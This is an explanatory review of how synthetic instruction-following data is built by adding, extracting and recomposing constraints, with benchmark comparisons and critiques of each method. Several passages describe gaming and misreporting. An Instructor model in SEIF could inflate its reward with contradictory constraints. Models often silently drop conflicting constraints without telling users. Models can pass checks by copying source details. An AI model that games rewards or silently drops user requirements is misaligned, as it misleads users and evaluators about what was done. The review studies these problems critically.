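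Ma and colleagues report that overall quality in the four tasks improved by an average of 8.7% over the fixed instruction and 3% over WizardLM, but the four gains they list over the fixed instruction (9.2%, 10.9%, 8.1% and 3.1%) average 7.8%. The 3% figure is more informative, since few developers who want a flexible model would train on a single instruction. Outsiders cannot rerun the comparison because company policy keeps the data and prompts secret.

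TCIA's advantage also does not hold on every public test. On IFEval, the TCIA model scored 68.95, below the WizardLM model's 72.46 and only slightly above the fixed-instruction model's 67.84. On InfoBench, which includes soft constraints, TCIA scored 81.26 to WizardLM's 79.54. TCIA therefore seems best suited to a company with a few known tasks whose conditions keep changing.

### Training a model to add constraints

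An, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *ULTRAIF*, avoid a database by training a model to add constraints directly. They call it a composer. They first had Llama 3.1 70B split requests from ShareGPT, removing one constraint at a time:

X → {(x₁, c₁, q₁), …, (xₙ, cₙ, qₙ)}

Here X is the original request, cᵢ is one of its constraints, xᵢ is the request without cᵢ, and qᵢ is a yes-or-no question that tests whether an answer meets cᵢ. For the tenant's word limit, xᵢ is the message without "under 120 words", and qᵢ is "Is the email under 120 words?"

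The composer then learns the reverse step:

Composer(xᵢ) → (X, qᵢ)

The composer takes the tenant's message without a word limit as input and is trained to output the version with one, along with the question. Because the input doesn't include the constraint cᵢ, the composer has no way to predict that the limit was 120 words. Over about 200,000 such pairs, it learns what kinds of conditions people tend to attach to what kinds of requests.

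Given a new request, the composer adds a constraint that a user might have set. For example, it added a focus on nature, food and local culture to a question about what to do in Okinawa, and in another request it required the explanation of a blockchain term to suit a ten-year-old. Developers can feed the result back in to add another constraint, and they keep the questions from every round to filter the answers later.

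An and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 10,000 of the resulting examples and compared it with copies trained on other data. AutoIF adds only constraints that a program can check, while Conifer uses GPT-4 to write instructions with several levels of difficulty. The IFEval scores are strict, and the FollowBench scores are soft and come from a judge model. The LiveBench scores cover only the instruction-following part of that benchmark.

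| Training data | Examples | IFEval | LiveBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraIF | 10,000 | 53.97 | 42.20 | 59.50 |
| AutoIF | 10,000 | 47.13 | 40.50 | 60.41 |
| Conifer | 13,000 | 46.40 | 45.60 | 52.42 |
| ShareGPT | 10,000 | 43.99 | 33.20 | 59.59 |
| Evol-Instruct | 10,000 | 41.96 | 44.90 | 43.87 |

UltraIF clearly leads on IFEval, but Conifer and Evol-Instruct do better on LiveBench, and AutoIF is slightly ahead on FollowBench. For Conifer and Evol-Instruct, An and colleagues used published datasets whose answers came from other models, so some of the difference may be due to the answers rather than the constraints.

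Their other experiments suggest that answers matter a great deal. Adding constraints for up to three rounds improved results by 0.73 to 1.66 points. Removing the filter that uses the evaluation questions lowered them by 3.35 to 5.36 points, and the loss grew as instructions became more complex. Longer constraint lists therefore help only if the developer can still find answers that meet them.

UltraIF scored 71.35 on IFEval with 175,000 examples for imitation and 20,000 preference pairs, this time with answers from an 8B model. Meta's instruction-tuned version of the same base model scored 69.13.

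### Building long lists from finished answers

TCIA and UltraIF add constraints one by one, which makes long lists risky because each new constraint has to fit all the others. *RECAST* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead starts from an existing answer and looks for constraints that it already meets. It uses about 30,000 instruction-answer pairs from a part of Tulu 3. Nine small programs extract hard constraints, such as the number of words or the first word of the answer. A model proposes soft constraints of ten types, including tone, style and topic, and a second model call removes those that the answer does not meet.

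This design protects against contradictions, because if one answer meets every constraint in the pool, the constraints can't exclude each other. But the protection is only as reliable as the check on the soft constraints. Human reviewers agreed with the model in 90.1% of cases, but according to the summary of the review, they looked at constraints that the model had removed, so the agreement rate is weak evidence of how many unmet constraints stayed in.

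A model then selects a coherent set from the pool, and four models each work the set into the original instruction. The same four models rank the versions, and the one with the best combined ranking wins. The voting prompt's only criteria are clarity and fluency, so a version that drops a constraint could win because it reads better. The prompt for writing the versions is also flawed, because its first worked example combines "at least 20 lines" with "haiku", which normally has three lines.

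The process cost about $175 and produced 29,939 examples with an average of 13.4 constraints each. Nearly four in five examples have at least ten. Guo and colleagues tested the effect with lists of 5, 10 and 15 constraints, and with every constraint available for the item, sometimes more than 30. The table gives strict scores.

| Model | 5 | 10 | 15 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the original Tulu 3 part | 19.5 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
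| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on RECAST | 18.5 | 9.5 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| The same, with reinforcement learning added | 17.0 | 12.5 | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| GPT-4o | 22.5 | 10.5 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.0 | 19.0 | 13.0 | 13.5 |

Training on long lists improved performance on long lists and slightly reduced it on short ones. Even in the best result for the full list in this table, more than six in seven answers broke at least one constraint. Most failures came from hard constraints. With five constraints, GPT-4o met all the soft ones in 89.5% of cases but all the hard ones in only 24.5%.

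The trained models also had an advantage because the test items came from the same collection as their training data. The gains were small on outside tests. With Llama, RECAST raised the loose IFEval score from 73.94 to 76.34 and the strict FollowBench score from 55.44 to 57.10. With Qwen2.5 7B, the IFEval score fell slightly.

Guo and colleagues also tried keeping the old answers and changing only the instructions. This lowered the Llama model's average from 26.96 without RECAST to 18.33, whereas changing both raised it to 30.54. These averages include separate scores for hard and soft constraints, so they are higher than the strict scores in the table. The size of the drop is surprising, because the old answers should have met the constraints that the programs and the model had extracted. Guo and colleagues blame inconsistencies between the new instructions and the old answers, which suggests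 that the check on the pool or the rewriting lets through quite a few errors.

### Drift and repetition

Added constraints can become irrelevant to a task even when the task stays the same. In *MulDimIF*, for instance, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2026) add constraints to the question "What is the largest animal?" After several rounds, the answer must contain 10 to 20 words, and any table in it may have at most three rows. Naming the blue whale doesn't require a table, and the row limit tests nothing because an answer without a table meets it automatically.

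Drift does more harm when a constraint requires facts that the request lacks. In *SEIF* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2026), a model adds harder constraints over three rounds. One task is to turn a short restaurant record into a sentence. The record gives the restaurant's name, its Indian food, a low customer rating and a nearby café. By the third round, the sentence has to describe the restaurant's ambience and service with specific adjectives, so a model that follows this constraint would have to make those details up.

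TCIA has a similar problem with the tenant's request. "Ask for a repair this week" is on the constraint list, so the search can remove it or replace it with "ask for a meeting this week". The new request is still for an email to the landlord about the boiler, and would probably count as on task, but the email would no longer ask for a repair. Developers can prevent this by locking the constraints that state the purpose of the request.

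A model that invents constraints without drawing on outside sources tends to repeat the same few ideas. Ma and colleagues print six constraints that WizardLM's method added to a prompt for meeting summaries, and five of them require key metrics or performance indicators. Constraints taken from a large database or from real answers vary more. However, TCIA's replacement step looks for the closest match, so it can replace "be polite but firm" with "keep a firm but polite tone", which adds an example that teaches a model little new.

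### Contradictions and hard combinations

A developer who adds constraints wants instructions that are difficult but not impossible, and the two are easy to confuse. Under the rule Ren and colleagues give their filter, a list contains a contradiction only if no possible answer could meet every constraint. The filter should keep lists that are merely hard. In their examples, an all-lowercase text whose second paragraph must begin with "Agreement" is contradictory, while a 100-word book review with three plot points, two character analyses and a fixed opening and ending is only hard.

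Applied to additions to the tenant's request, the rule gives these results:

| Added constraint | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Write at least 200 words | Contradiction | The tenant's limit is 120 words |
| Give the boiler's serial number and invent nothing | Contradiction | The request contains no serial number |
| Write the email as a single sentence | Hard | A sentence can run through three bullets |
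| Stay under 30 words | Hard | A very short email can still include everything |

An example proves the last verdict: "Dear landlord, the boiler is still broken. I reported it on 3 November, 6 November and 10 November. Please repair it this week. Thank you." This message takes about 25 words with the dates in bullets. A reviewer who judges by intuition might well have rejected the limit as impossible.

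The distinction is especially important in SEIF, which trains one copy of a model, the Instructor, to add constraints and another, the Follower, to answer. The Instructor's reward is one minus the share of constraints that the answer meets, so it rises when the Follower fails. Contradictory constraints guarantee some failure, so adding them would be an easy way to increase the reward. The filter therefore gives contradictory instructions a reward of zero. Yet the list of constraint types that SEIF gives the Instructor includes "contradictory constraints", with a five-character quotation of 1,000 words as the example.

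Training with the filter raised Qwen2.5 7B's score from 47.0 to 51.0 on CFBench, a benchmark of instructions with many constraints, and from 55.1 to 59.0 on FollowBench. Without the filter, the trained model scored 45.0 and 54.9, slightly below the untrained model. On IFEval, the gain without the filter was about a third of the gain with it.

The filter was about 80% accurate on 400 instructions, half of which people had edited to contain conflicts. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 new instructions contain a contradiction and that the filter is right 80% of the time on both kinds. It removes 80 of the contradictory instructions but also 180 of the 900 sound ones. Contradictions drop from 10% of the data to 2.7% (20 of 740), but more than two-thirds of the discarded instructions were sound. If those sound instructions are mostly the hard combinations, the filter removes some of the most useful training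 examples.

### Whether models notice conflicts

Stronger models can find conflicts more reliably when asked to look for them. For *ConInstruct*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 simple instructions, had GPT-4o expand them with six types of constraint, and then added a constraint that clashed with an existing one. Human annotators corrected the results, which left 864 instructions with a single conflict each to compare with the 100 conflict-free originals.

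The models had to classify each instruction by whether it contained a conflict. He and colleagues report F1, which combines precision and recall. DeepSeek-R1 reached 91.5%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 87.3% and GPT-4o 84.9%. These scores are good but less impressive than they look, because a model that always answered "yes" would score 67% on a test with equal numbers of instructions with and without conflicts. Open models with fewer than 7 billion parameters often did worse than random guessing.

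Conflicts between constraints of different types were harder to find. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 92.7% when both constraints were of the same type, such as two length limits, but 74.6% when they were of different types, such as a required phrase and a style. This is a problem for methods that deliberately mix types, because a check that catches "under 120 words" beside "at least 200 words" may miss a required phrase that breaks the tenant's ban on legal threats.

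Some of the conflicts are also debatable. In one example, an email must begin with "I hope this message finds you well" and also start with an apology. "I hope this message finds you well, and I am sorry to trouble you" arguably meets both conditions under SEIF's rule.

Models rarely mention a conflict when they are just asked to write the answer. When the instruction contained one or two conflicts, GPT-4o answered without comment in 97.5% of cases. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did best, alerting the user in 45% of cases, usually by asking for clarification. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may mention conflicts more often.

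A fluent answer from the teacher model doesn't show that the instruction makes sense. If the instruction requires an email to be both 120 and 200 words long, the teacher will probably follow one limit and write a good email. A model trained on that pair learns to drop a constraint without telling the user. He et al. show that asking separately whether the constraints conflict catches such problems much better than waiting for the teacher to point them out.

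### Can constraints from real users replace the check?

An and colleagues argue that checking UltraIF's added constraints for consistency would waste money, because its composer learns from constraints that real users set and its additions should therefore suit the request. Elsewhere in the paper, they claim only that the method reduces the risk of inconsistencies.

The weaker claim is plausible. The constraints in each training example came from the same request, so the composer is trained mostly on combinations that work. Methods that pick constraints from a fixed list lack this advantage. Ye and colleagues also start from ShareGPT requests, but they add constraints from randomly chosen categories. They check for conflicts after every addition and discard the instructions that fail.

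The stronger claim does not follow, because the composer writes new constraints for requests that never had them, and over several rounds it builds on its own additions. It also learns from real users' requests, which can contain contradictions, especially when they are long.

An and colleagues did not count the contradictions in their data. They report that 85% of UltraIF's examples for imitation passed their filters, compared with 20% for AutoIF, but the two methods filter differently, and a high pass rate shows only that answers met the conditions the filter checked. The losses in SEIF without a filter don't show how common contradictions are in UltraIF's data either, because SEIF rewards its Instructor for making the Follower fail, while UltraIF's composer gets no such reward.

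UltraIF's evaluation questions catch some contradictions. If the composer adds "under 120 words" in one round and "at least 200 words" in the next, no answer can pass both questions, so the example is dropped. But the questions cover only what the composer added. If the tenant's own message sets the 120-word limit and the composer adds the 200-word minimum, the only question is whether the email has at least 200 words. A 220-word email passes, and the resulting training example teaches the model to ignore the tenant's limit. Splitting the original request first and writing questions for its constraints too would catch these conflicts, but would require a few more model calls per request.

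## Taking constraints from texts that already exist

RECAST takes its constraints from existing answers, so each set of constraints should have at least one answer that meets all of them. Researchers call the general technique constraint back-translation. It doesn't require translating between languages, though MURI, a multilingual dataset, applies a related method across languages.

Suppose the tenant already has a good email to the landlord. A model could write these constraints from it:

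| What the email does | Constraint | Would the tenant have set it? |
|---|---|---|
| Has 104 words | Write between 90 and 120 words | Probably |
| Lists three dates in bullets | List the three dates in bullets | Yes |
| Contains no question marks | Do not use question marks | Hardly |
| Offers the plumber access on Thursday afternoon | Offer access on Thursday afternoon | Only if the tenant had planned it |

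The tenant's ban on legal threats is harder to recover. The email contains no legal threats, but it also doesn't mention the rent or the neighbours, and nothing in the text shows which omission mattered to the tenant.

### The 2024 method

Qi, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Constraint Back-translation Improves Complex Instruction Following of Large Language Models*, started with 4,500 instruction-answer pairs from four public datasets. They accepted only answers of more than 300 words, to get a variety of constraints from each, so an email like the tenant's would not have qualified. They then built their dataset, Crab, in four steps:

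1. Llama 3 70B reads the instruction and the answer and writes constraints that the answer meets. The prompt gives 13 types as examples, such as writing style and number of paragraphs.
2. The same model checks the answer against each constraint and drops those it fails.
3. Python scripts add six more types, including length and keywords. For length, the script counts the words and picks a random range that includes the count.
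4. Software removes near-duplicates, usually draws six to eight constraints at random, shuffles them and adds them to the instruction.

This produced 13,500 examples, about three for each original pair, with an average of 7.1 constraints.

The main advantage is that the teacher model only has to recognise that a text has three paragraphs and a friendly tone, which is easier than writing one that meets seven conditions at once. Qi and colleagues also argue that answers written without constraints are better. They had Llama 3 70B answer 100 instructions with and without constraints, and GPT-4o more often gave the unconstrained answers full marks for qualities such as fluency and coherence. But GPT-4o graded only the quality of the writing, so the comparison doesn't show which answers would have served the user better.

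Qi and colleagues trained two small models on Crab mixed with ShareGPT conversations. The fairest comparison is with models trained on ShareGPT alone, although their scores come from other papers. The table lists strict scores for IFEval and soft scores for FollowBench.

| Model and training data | IFEval | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, ShareGPT | 37.5 | 53.8 |
| Mistral 7B, ShareGPT and Crab | 47.9 | 55.9 |
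| Llama 3 8B, ShareGPT | 23.7 | 38.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, ShareGPT and Crab | 39.4 | 50.7 |

The gains on IFEval are large, but the Llama comparison probably overstates Crab's gain, because the ShareGPT model scored below the untrained Llama (25.7). Mistral's gain on FollowBench is small and disappears on instructions with four or five constraints. Crab also did clearly worse on style than Conifer, whose answers GPT-4 wrote to fit the instructions. Back-translation can only find styles that the answers already have, and few existing answers are written in a style like Shakespeare's.

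Some of the benefit came from also using the data for what Qi and colleagues call reverse training, in which the model sees an instruction and its answer and has to produce the constraints. Leaving out reverse training lowered Mistral's average IFEval score from 54.5 to 52.1, while leaving out ordinary training to imitate Crab's answers lowered it only to 53.9.

### How a guaranteed answer can still fail

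The guarantee depends on reading the text correctly. Qi and colleagues reviewed 50 examples and found little noise, but the example they print has an obvious error. A beginner asks for an easy sequence of moves for a Rubik's cube, and one of the new constraints requires every word of the answer to have at least 15 characters. The answer falls far short of this but would satisfy "at most 15 characters", so the script or its template may have reversed the condition. This type of constraint appears in about a fifth of Crab.

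The same example shows how back-translation can turn a mistake in the answer into a requirement. The answer gives the length of its sequence as 10 moves but lists 13. Llama 3 then rewrote the question to ask for 10 moves or fewer, a limit the answer exceeds. A check that relies on the answer's stated length will miss this.

Even a correct constraint from a valid answer can make a task harder. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, collected problems that a model had solved, wrote five constraints based on its correct solution, and gave it the same problem again with those constraints added. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 91.4% of the problems again, averaged over maths, code and questions that require several facts. Many models with 32 to 72 billion parameters solved 65% to 82%.

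About half of this loss also occurs without constraints. When Qwen2.5 7B retried maths problems it had already solved, it solved 86.5% with constraints added and 92.7% when the researchers instead paraphrased the problems to the same length. Some constraints were also wrong. In a manual check, 5 of 200 did not match the solution. At that rate, about 12% of lists with five constraints contain at least one error (1 − 0.975⁵), if the errors are independent.

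The added difficulty may be useful for training, because models need practice with such instructions. The method is still in use. For example, *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026) describes a prompt that extracts checkable constraints from existing reference translations.

### Inventing a user who needs the answer

Constraints alone don't explain why anyone would make a request. The tenant's message mentions a broken boiler, a baby and three earlier reports, and a model wouldn't find these details by counting words. *From REAL to SYNTHETIC* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) supplies such context with a method called attributed grounding, which treats a request as the product of a document with background knowledge, a user, and the user's motivation for asking.

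The method starts with 29,000 demanding requests that people had typed. For each one, software searches the web for a relevant page, and Llama 3 70B generates a description of who might have read it and why they would make the request. These cases then serve as examples for a smaller Llama model, which takes a new web page, generates a user and a motivation, and writes the request that this user would make. Given a page about tenants' rights, it might describe a parent with a broken boiler who has already complained three times, and then write something like the tenant's message.

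This also helps with constraints that require missing facts, such as the boiler's serial number. A model that invents the whole situation can put the number in the request.

The resulting dataset, SynthQuestions, has a million requests. A model trained on 100,000 of these grounded requests scored 15.63 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general helpfulness. Models trained on requests written without documents, users or motivations scored about 10.7. The ablation removed all three at once, so the gain may come mostly from the documents.

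However, a request can contain detailed context without setting constraints. Zhu and colleagues split each request into the ability and knowledge it requires, the expected output and any extra information, but they do not list constraints. In their printed example, a medical researcher asks how to design a genetic test for thyroid samples. The request includes many technical details from the web page but sets no length, format or tone. The model trained on the full dataset scored 57.05 on IFEval, compared with 74.08 for Meta's instruction-tuned version of the same model. Zhu and colleagues also did not check the dataset for fabricated facts.

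### Rewriting web pages

*Instruction-Tuning Data Synthesis from Scratch via Web Reconstruction* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses web pages in two ways. In two-thirds of the examples, the page is part of the instruction. A model writes a request to rework the page, with constraints on things like length, style and structure, and then carries it out. In the other third, the page is the starting point for the answer. The model infers what request the page would answer, drafts an answer without the page as input, and then improves the draft with facts from the page.

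The second approach addresses a weakness of back-translation. Most web pages make poor answers because they contain menus, advertisements and digressions. Jiang and colleagues compared their method with plain instruction back-translation, which pairs the raw page with a guessed request, using the same pages and Llama 3 70B model for both. A Llama 3 8B model trained on 100,000 examples from their method scored 41.4 on IFEval (strict) and 25.3 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 26.9 and 5.2 for one trained on the same number of back-translation examples. Producing a version of the dataset with GPT-4o mini cost under $40.

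But once the page is rewritten, the answer is no longer guaranteed to meet the constraints. The guessed request describes the style and format of the original page, and nobody has checked the new text against that request. The prompt for improving the draft mentions quality and factual accuracy but not constraints. Skipping the improvement step lowered the AlpacaEval score from 34.2 to 31.6 but raised the IFEval score from 43.6 to 44.7. The IFEval difference is small, but it is consistent with the suspicion that adding facts to a draft can break its format.

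Compared with attributed grounding, web reconstruction produces more explicit constraints and less background for the request. The only background it infers is a short profile of the page's author, and leaving that out made little difference to the average scores. Web reconstruction is more useful for data about constraints, if the developer also checks the answers.

### The copying shortcut

A more basic objection is that the constraints can reveal the answer. Sharma, Kaur and colleagues (2026) point out in *UNSPECIFIC* that the model writing the constraints can copy details from the source text, and the tested model can then pass by copying them into its answer. For example, one constraint drawn from a news article about student protests in Alaska reads "Identify the Alaska Association of Student Government as the organizer of the protest", although the model that wrote it had instructions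 to avoid proper nouns. Any model that repeats the name meets the constraint. With enough constraints like this, a model can rebuild the article by putting them in order and adding transitions.

To measure the problem, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4.1 Mini turn local news articles into 25 instructions with 39 constraints each. The tested models wrote articles of about 500 words, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged which constraints the articles met. GPT-4.1 Mini then summarized each article at a quarter of its length, and Claude checked the constraints again. The summary should still meet constraints that shaped the whole article, but not those met only in a passing detail. GPT-5 Mini's full articles met 89.7% of the constraints, but their summaries met only 48.4%.

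Besides the summary check, their remedy has GPT-4.1 Mini read two similar articles and write only constraints that both meet. In the Alaska case, the resulting constraint omits the name and requires the article to cover the role of student government or community groups. This can make constraints too vague, such as "Include detailed accounts of the middle portion of events". So GPT-4.1 Mini also writes an article from the task alone and replaces every constraint that this article meets with a harder one. These articles met 53% of the shared constraints for news, 54% for blogs and 60% for stories, compared with 19% to 30% of constraints from a single text.

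With both parts, GPT-5 Mini's score fell from 89.7% to 78.2%, but the other combinations show that the two parts did different things:

| Source of constraints | Constraints made harder | Met in article | Met in summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| One article | None | 89.7 | 48.4 |
| One article | Those met without being asked for | 77.5 | 35.5 |
| Two articles | None | 95.1 | 65.7 |
| Two articles | Those met without being asked for | 78.2 | 46.5 |

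Making the constraints harder causes the fall to 78.2%, and the fall is just as large with one article. By itself, using two articles makes the test easier, but once both lists have been hardened, a higher share of constraints survives in the summary with two articles (46.5%) than with one (35.5%).

Hardening also undermines the reason for starting from a finished text. The source articles met the original constraints, but nobody knows whether any article meets the replacements, which make up about 21 of the 39 constraints for news. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that a few constraints may contradict each other.

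### How much copying matters

The summary figures overstate shallow compliance, because a 125-word summary leaves about three words for each of 39 constraints. Sharma and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-5 Mini to write 125-word news articles directly. These met 37.1% of the hardened single-article constraints, compared with 29.3% for summaries and 78.8% for full articles in the same run. Most of the drop from full articles to summaries therefore comes from length. For Llama 3 8B, the short articles did much better than the summaries (21.2% against 6.5%), so shallow compliance seems to be a larger problem for that model.

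The results also depend on the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.5's news summaries met 24.2% of single-article constraints when Claude Haiku 4.5 was the judge, but 7.5% when GPT-5 Nano was. The two judges gave almost identical results on the full articles.

Copying isn't always a fault either. The tenant wants the email to repeat three dates, and an email that replaced them with "several occasions in November" would be worse. A 30-word summary of a good boiler email might well drop the dates, but that wouldn't make the email superficial. Copying is a problem when the user expects the model to come up with the details, as in a story or a news feature. Sharma and colleagues suggest that training on copied constraints may teach models the shortcut, but they didn't train any models to test this.

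They also tested whether the constraints seem natural. Paid online workers wrote constraints for the same tasks, and two raters with computer science degrees compared these with the synthetic ones. When the synthetic constraints came from a single article, the raters preferred the human constraint in 59% of comparisons and the synthetic one in 36%. When the synthetic constraints came from two articles and were hardened, the raters slightly preferred them, by 48% to 41%.

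This evidence is weak. Each rater judged only 25 pairs per method, so a lead of seven points could easily be due to chance. The raters agreed in 60% of cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.31, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. That kappa implies a chance level of about 42%, because the raters seldom chose a tie, rather than the 33% that Sharma and colleagues give for random guessing. People paid a dollar per task also invented the human constraints, which may differ from what someone with a real need would ask for.

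### Real requests or finished texts

Real requests contain conditions that somebody wanted, but only about three each in WildIFEval. A finished article can supply 39, but many are details its author happened to include. A specific constraint can still be natural, since real users ask for specific content too. But the tenant knew the three dates before writing, while nobody asking for an article about a protest knows every detail of the finished piece.

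Developers can combine the two sources by taking the wording and conditions of a request from a person and the facts from a web page. In *FineInstructions*, Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026) turned about 18 million real queries into templates with gaps for names and circumstances. Software matches each web page with suitable templates. A small model then fills the gaps from the page and builds an answer, at least 80% of which consists of excerpts from the page.

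This doesn't guarantee that the answer meets the conditions. If a template requires a complaint letter of under 120 words and the page's sample letter has 180, the excerpt breaks the limit. A judge model removes weak pairs, but it scores whether the answer addresses the query without irrelevant or repetitive material, so it could easily fail to catch the excess length.

*ComplexIF* (2026) takes topics from real requests and constraints from a bank in which each constraint has its own checker. It keeps a task only if some response passes every check. Like back-translation, this ensures that each task is possible, but it doesn't reveal the contents of a source text. However, it also removes possible tasks that were too hard for the models that wrote the responses.

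For imitation data, a sensible compromise is to take the types of constraint from real requests and their values from the finished answer. In logs of real requests, people set word limits and ask for bulleted lists, and a program can count the words and bullets in an answer. For a 104-word email, it would write "under 120 words" and add no constraints about question marks or Thursday afternoon.

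## Writing the final instruction and checking what was lost

Once the list of constraints is final, a model or a program combines it with the task and context into one instruction. If this step, called recomposition, drops or changes a constraint, later grades will be wrong.

### A visible list or flowing prose

The simplest method is to print the task and context, followed by a numbered list of the constraints. A program can do this without a model. Because every constraint keeps its exact wording, a text search shows whether one is missing.

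However, many people don't write to chatbots in numbered lists. The tenant put the word limit, the tone and the ban on legal threats in one sentence, after the story about the boiler. A model trained only on numbered lists might miss conditions in a paragraph like that.

*IFHierBench* (Mao and Chen, 2026), a test with constraints on parts of an answer, uses a program to fill in a template sentence for each constraint. The program usually merges neighbouring sentences when a suitable template exists, so that a headline "must include 'report' and 'policy' and contain at most 60 characters". This keeps the constraints intact, but Mao and Chen acknowledge that the wording is more uniform than in prompts that people write.

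A model can write more natural prose, but it may follow the constraints instead of restating them. For *LIFT*, a test and training set for drafting documents, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) had a model make the opening of their requests sound more natural. Sometimes it wrote the request itself in capital letters, or in German with emoji, because the document was supposed to be written that way. They dropped this step and released only requests made from templates. Given the tenant's list, such a model might write the email to the landlord instead of a request for one.

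Some tasks in the LIFT training data have a bulleted block of constraints for each section of the document, while others state all the constraints in running prose. Goldstein and colleagues trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on each layout alone and on a mixture of the two. On the prose tasks, it scored 0.604 before training, 0.805 after training on bulleted tasks only, and 0.896 after training on the mixture. On the bulleted tasks, it scored 0.691 before training, 0.798 after training on prose tasks only, and 0.919 after training on the mixture. These results favour using both layouts, although the two kinds of task also differ in other ways.

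The layout may matter less for the strongest models. Mao and Chen found that Claude Opus 4.6 almost always began its reasoning by copying the constraints into a numbered list.

### TCIA's loop

Ma and colleagues have a model write the instruction and then check the result against the list. For the tenant, the first draft might look like this:

> Write a polite but firm email to my landlord about the broken boiler, asking for a repair this week. Include a bulleted list of the three dates I reported it, and stay under 120 words.

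A second prompt gives a model the constraints and the draft, and asks whether the draft covers each constraint. The model must answer yes or no and give a reason for every no. Here it should answer yes four times and no once, because the draft omits the ban on legal threats.

The model then gets a third prompt with the task, the constraints and this criticism, and writes a compact instruction that should contain all of the information and nothing else. The new draft might end with "and don't threaten legal action", and the check runs again. The loop stops when every answer is yes or after a maximum number of retries, so the final instruction can still be missing a constraint.

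Claude 3.5 Sonnet then scores each instruction from 1 to 5 on validity and self-consistency. For validity, it checks whether each part is relevant to the main goal and whether the instruction contains wrong assumptions. For self-consistency, it looks for direct and indirect contradictions, and for ambiguous requirements that could lead to conflicts. Ma and colleagues don't give the score below which TCIA discards an instruction.

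Only the self-consistency score catches contradictions between constraints. If the software has added "write at least 200 words" to the tenant's list, which already has a conflicting length limit, a draft with both limits passes the first check because it includes each one.

### Errors that pass the loop

The coverage check compares the instruction with the constraint list, and the two scoring prompts contain only the finished instruction. None of the three includes the tenant's original message, so they can miss many errors.

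| Error | Result of the coverage check |
|---|---|
| The split left out the ban on legal threats | Passes, because the check has no such item to ask about |
| The split changed "under 120 words" to "about 120 words" | Passes if the instruction repeats the wrong limit |
| The split added "mention the baby" | Fails until the instruction mentions the baby |
| Recomposition added "include a subject line" | Passes, because the check ignores additions |
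| Recomposition asked for a letter instead of an email | Can pass, because the checking prompt doesn't include the task |

The loop does harm when it checks for the invented constraint about the baby. If the model that writes the instruction leaves the baby out, the check sends the draft back until it includes the error. The two scores don't help either, because every version in the table is a sensible request without contradictions and could get 5 out of 5 on both.

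The yes-or-no question is also rather coarse. The tenant's word limit was mandatory, but a lenient model may count it as covered even if the final instruction reads "ideally under 120 words".

### Checking against the original words

A checker can catch all of these errors by comparing the new instruction with the tenant's message, but the comparison must run in both directions. The checker first looks in the instruction for each condition from the message, to find any that were lost. The checker then looks in the message for the source of each condition in the instruction, to find any that were invented.

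It helps to ask the checker to quote the message each time. For "mention the baby", the closest words are "we have a baby at home", which a reviewer can immediately see is a fact and not a request.

However, developers change constraints on purpose, so a direct comparison can report a loss where there is no error, for example if TCIA's search has removed the ban on legal threats. Repeating the comparison for each of the 2,000 variants that TCIA makes from one request would also be wasteful. It takes less work to check the split against the original once, correct it, and then use the loop for the variants. The loop's main weakness is that it relies on the list being right, which matters much less once the list has been corrected.

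The checker can still make the same mistake as the splitter, such as overlooking the ban, especially if both are the same model. A different model or a person is therefore a better choice.

### What a flat list drops

Even when every constraint survives, the list can lose the connections between them. Ma and colleagues print a request for code that sets up a group of servers behind a load balancer, which distributes traffic among them. Their list requires the servers, the load balancer and access from the internet, but no item requires the load balancer to be in front of the servers. A grader following the list literally could accept code that never connects the two.

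The same problem can affect the tenant's bullets. Good splitting separates unrelated conditions, but a model that splits too much might turn "list the three dates in bullets" into "use bullets" and "include the three dates". This keeps both details but loses the requirement that the dates be in bullets. The table shows this and three similar cases, in wording the tenant might have used.

| Connection | Tenant's wording | Flat list | Consequence |
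|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | List the three dates in bullets | Use bullets. Include the three dates. | An email with bullets everywhere except at the dates passes |
| Order | Describe the fault first, then give the dates | Describe the fault. Give the dates. | An email that starts with the dates passes |
| Condition | If it gets too long, leave out the baby | Leave out the baby. | A short email that mentions the baby fails |
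| Alternative | Offer Tuesday or Thursday for the visit | Offer Tuesday. Offer Thursday. | An email that offers only Tuesday fails |

A program check can lose a constraint's scope even if the instruction is worded correctly. A checker that looks for three bullets and three dates separately would pass an email with the dates in a sentence and three complaints in bullets. The checker has to find the bullets first and then look for the dates inside them.

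Mao and Chen build their checkers this way. In one of their examples, a financial report needs an executive summary with a subsection called "Highlights", which must mention "YoY" (year on year). A checker for a flat list would accept "YoY" anywhere, even if the report had no executive summary. Theirs finds the summary, then the subsection, then searches that subsection for the term. If it can't find a section, every requirement for that section's contents fails.

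Such nesting is common in prompts that developers write for their applications. Mao and Chen examined 1,232 prompt templates from software projects on GitHub. Of the 606 that set an output format, 411 (68%) placed at least one requirement on a part of the output. That is a third of all the templates. Ordinary chatbot users probably do this less often.

### How much scope matters

LIFT gives some idea of what happens when constraints lose their scope. In its scoped tasks, the model gets an outline, and each constraint applies to one section. In its flat tasks, there is no outline and every constraint applies to the whole document. Goldstein and colleagues tested 17 models, including these five:

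| Model | Scoped tasks | Flat tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.59 | 0.71 |

The strong models did much worse on flat tasks, even though these have at most ten constraints and the scoped tasks have as many as 80. When Goldstein and colleagues compared only tasks with ten constraints or fewer, all but one of the models still scored significantly lower on the flat ones.

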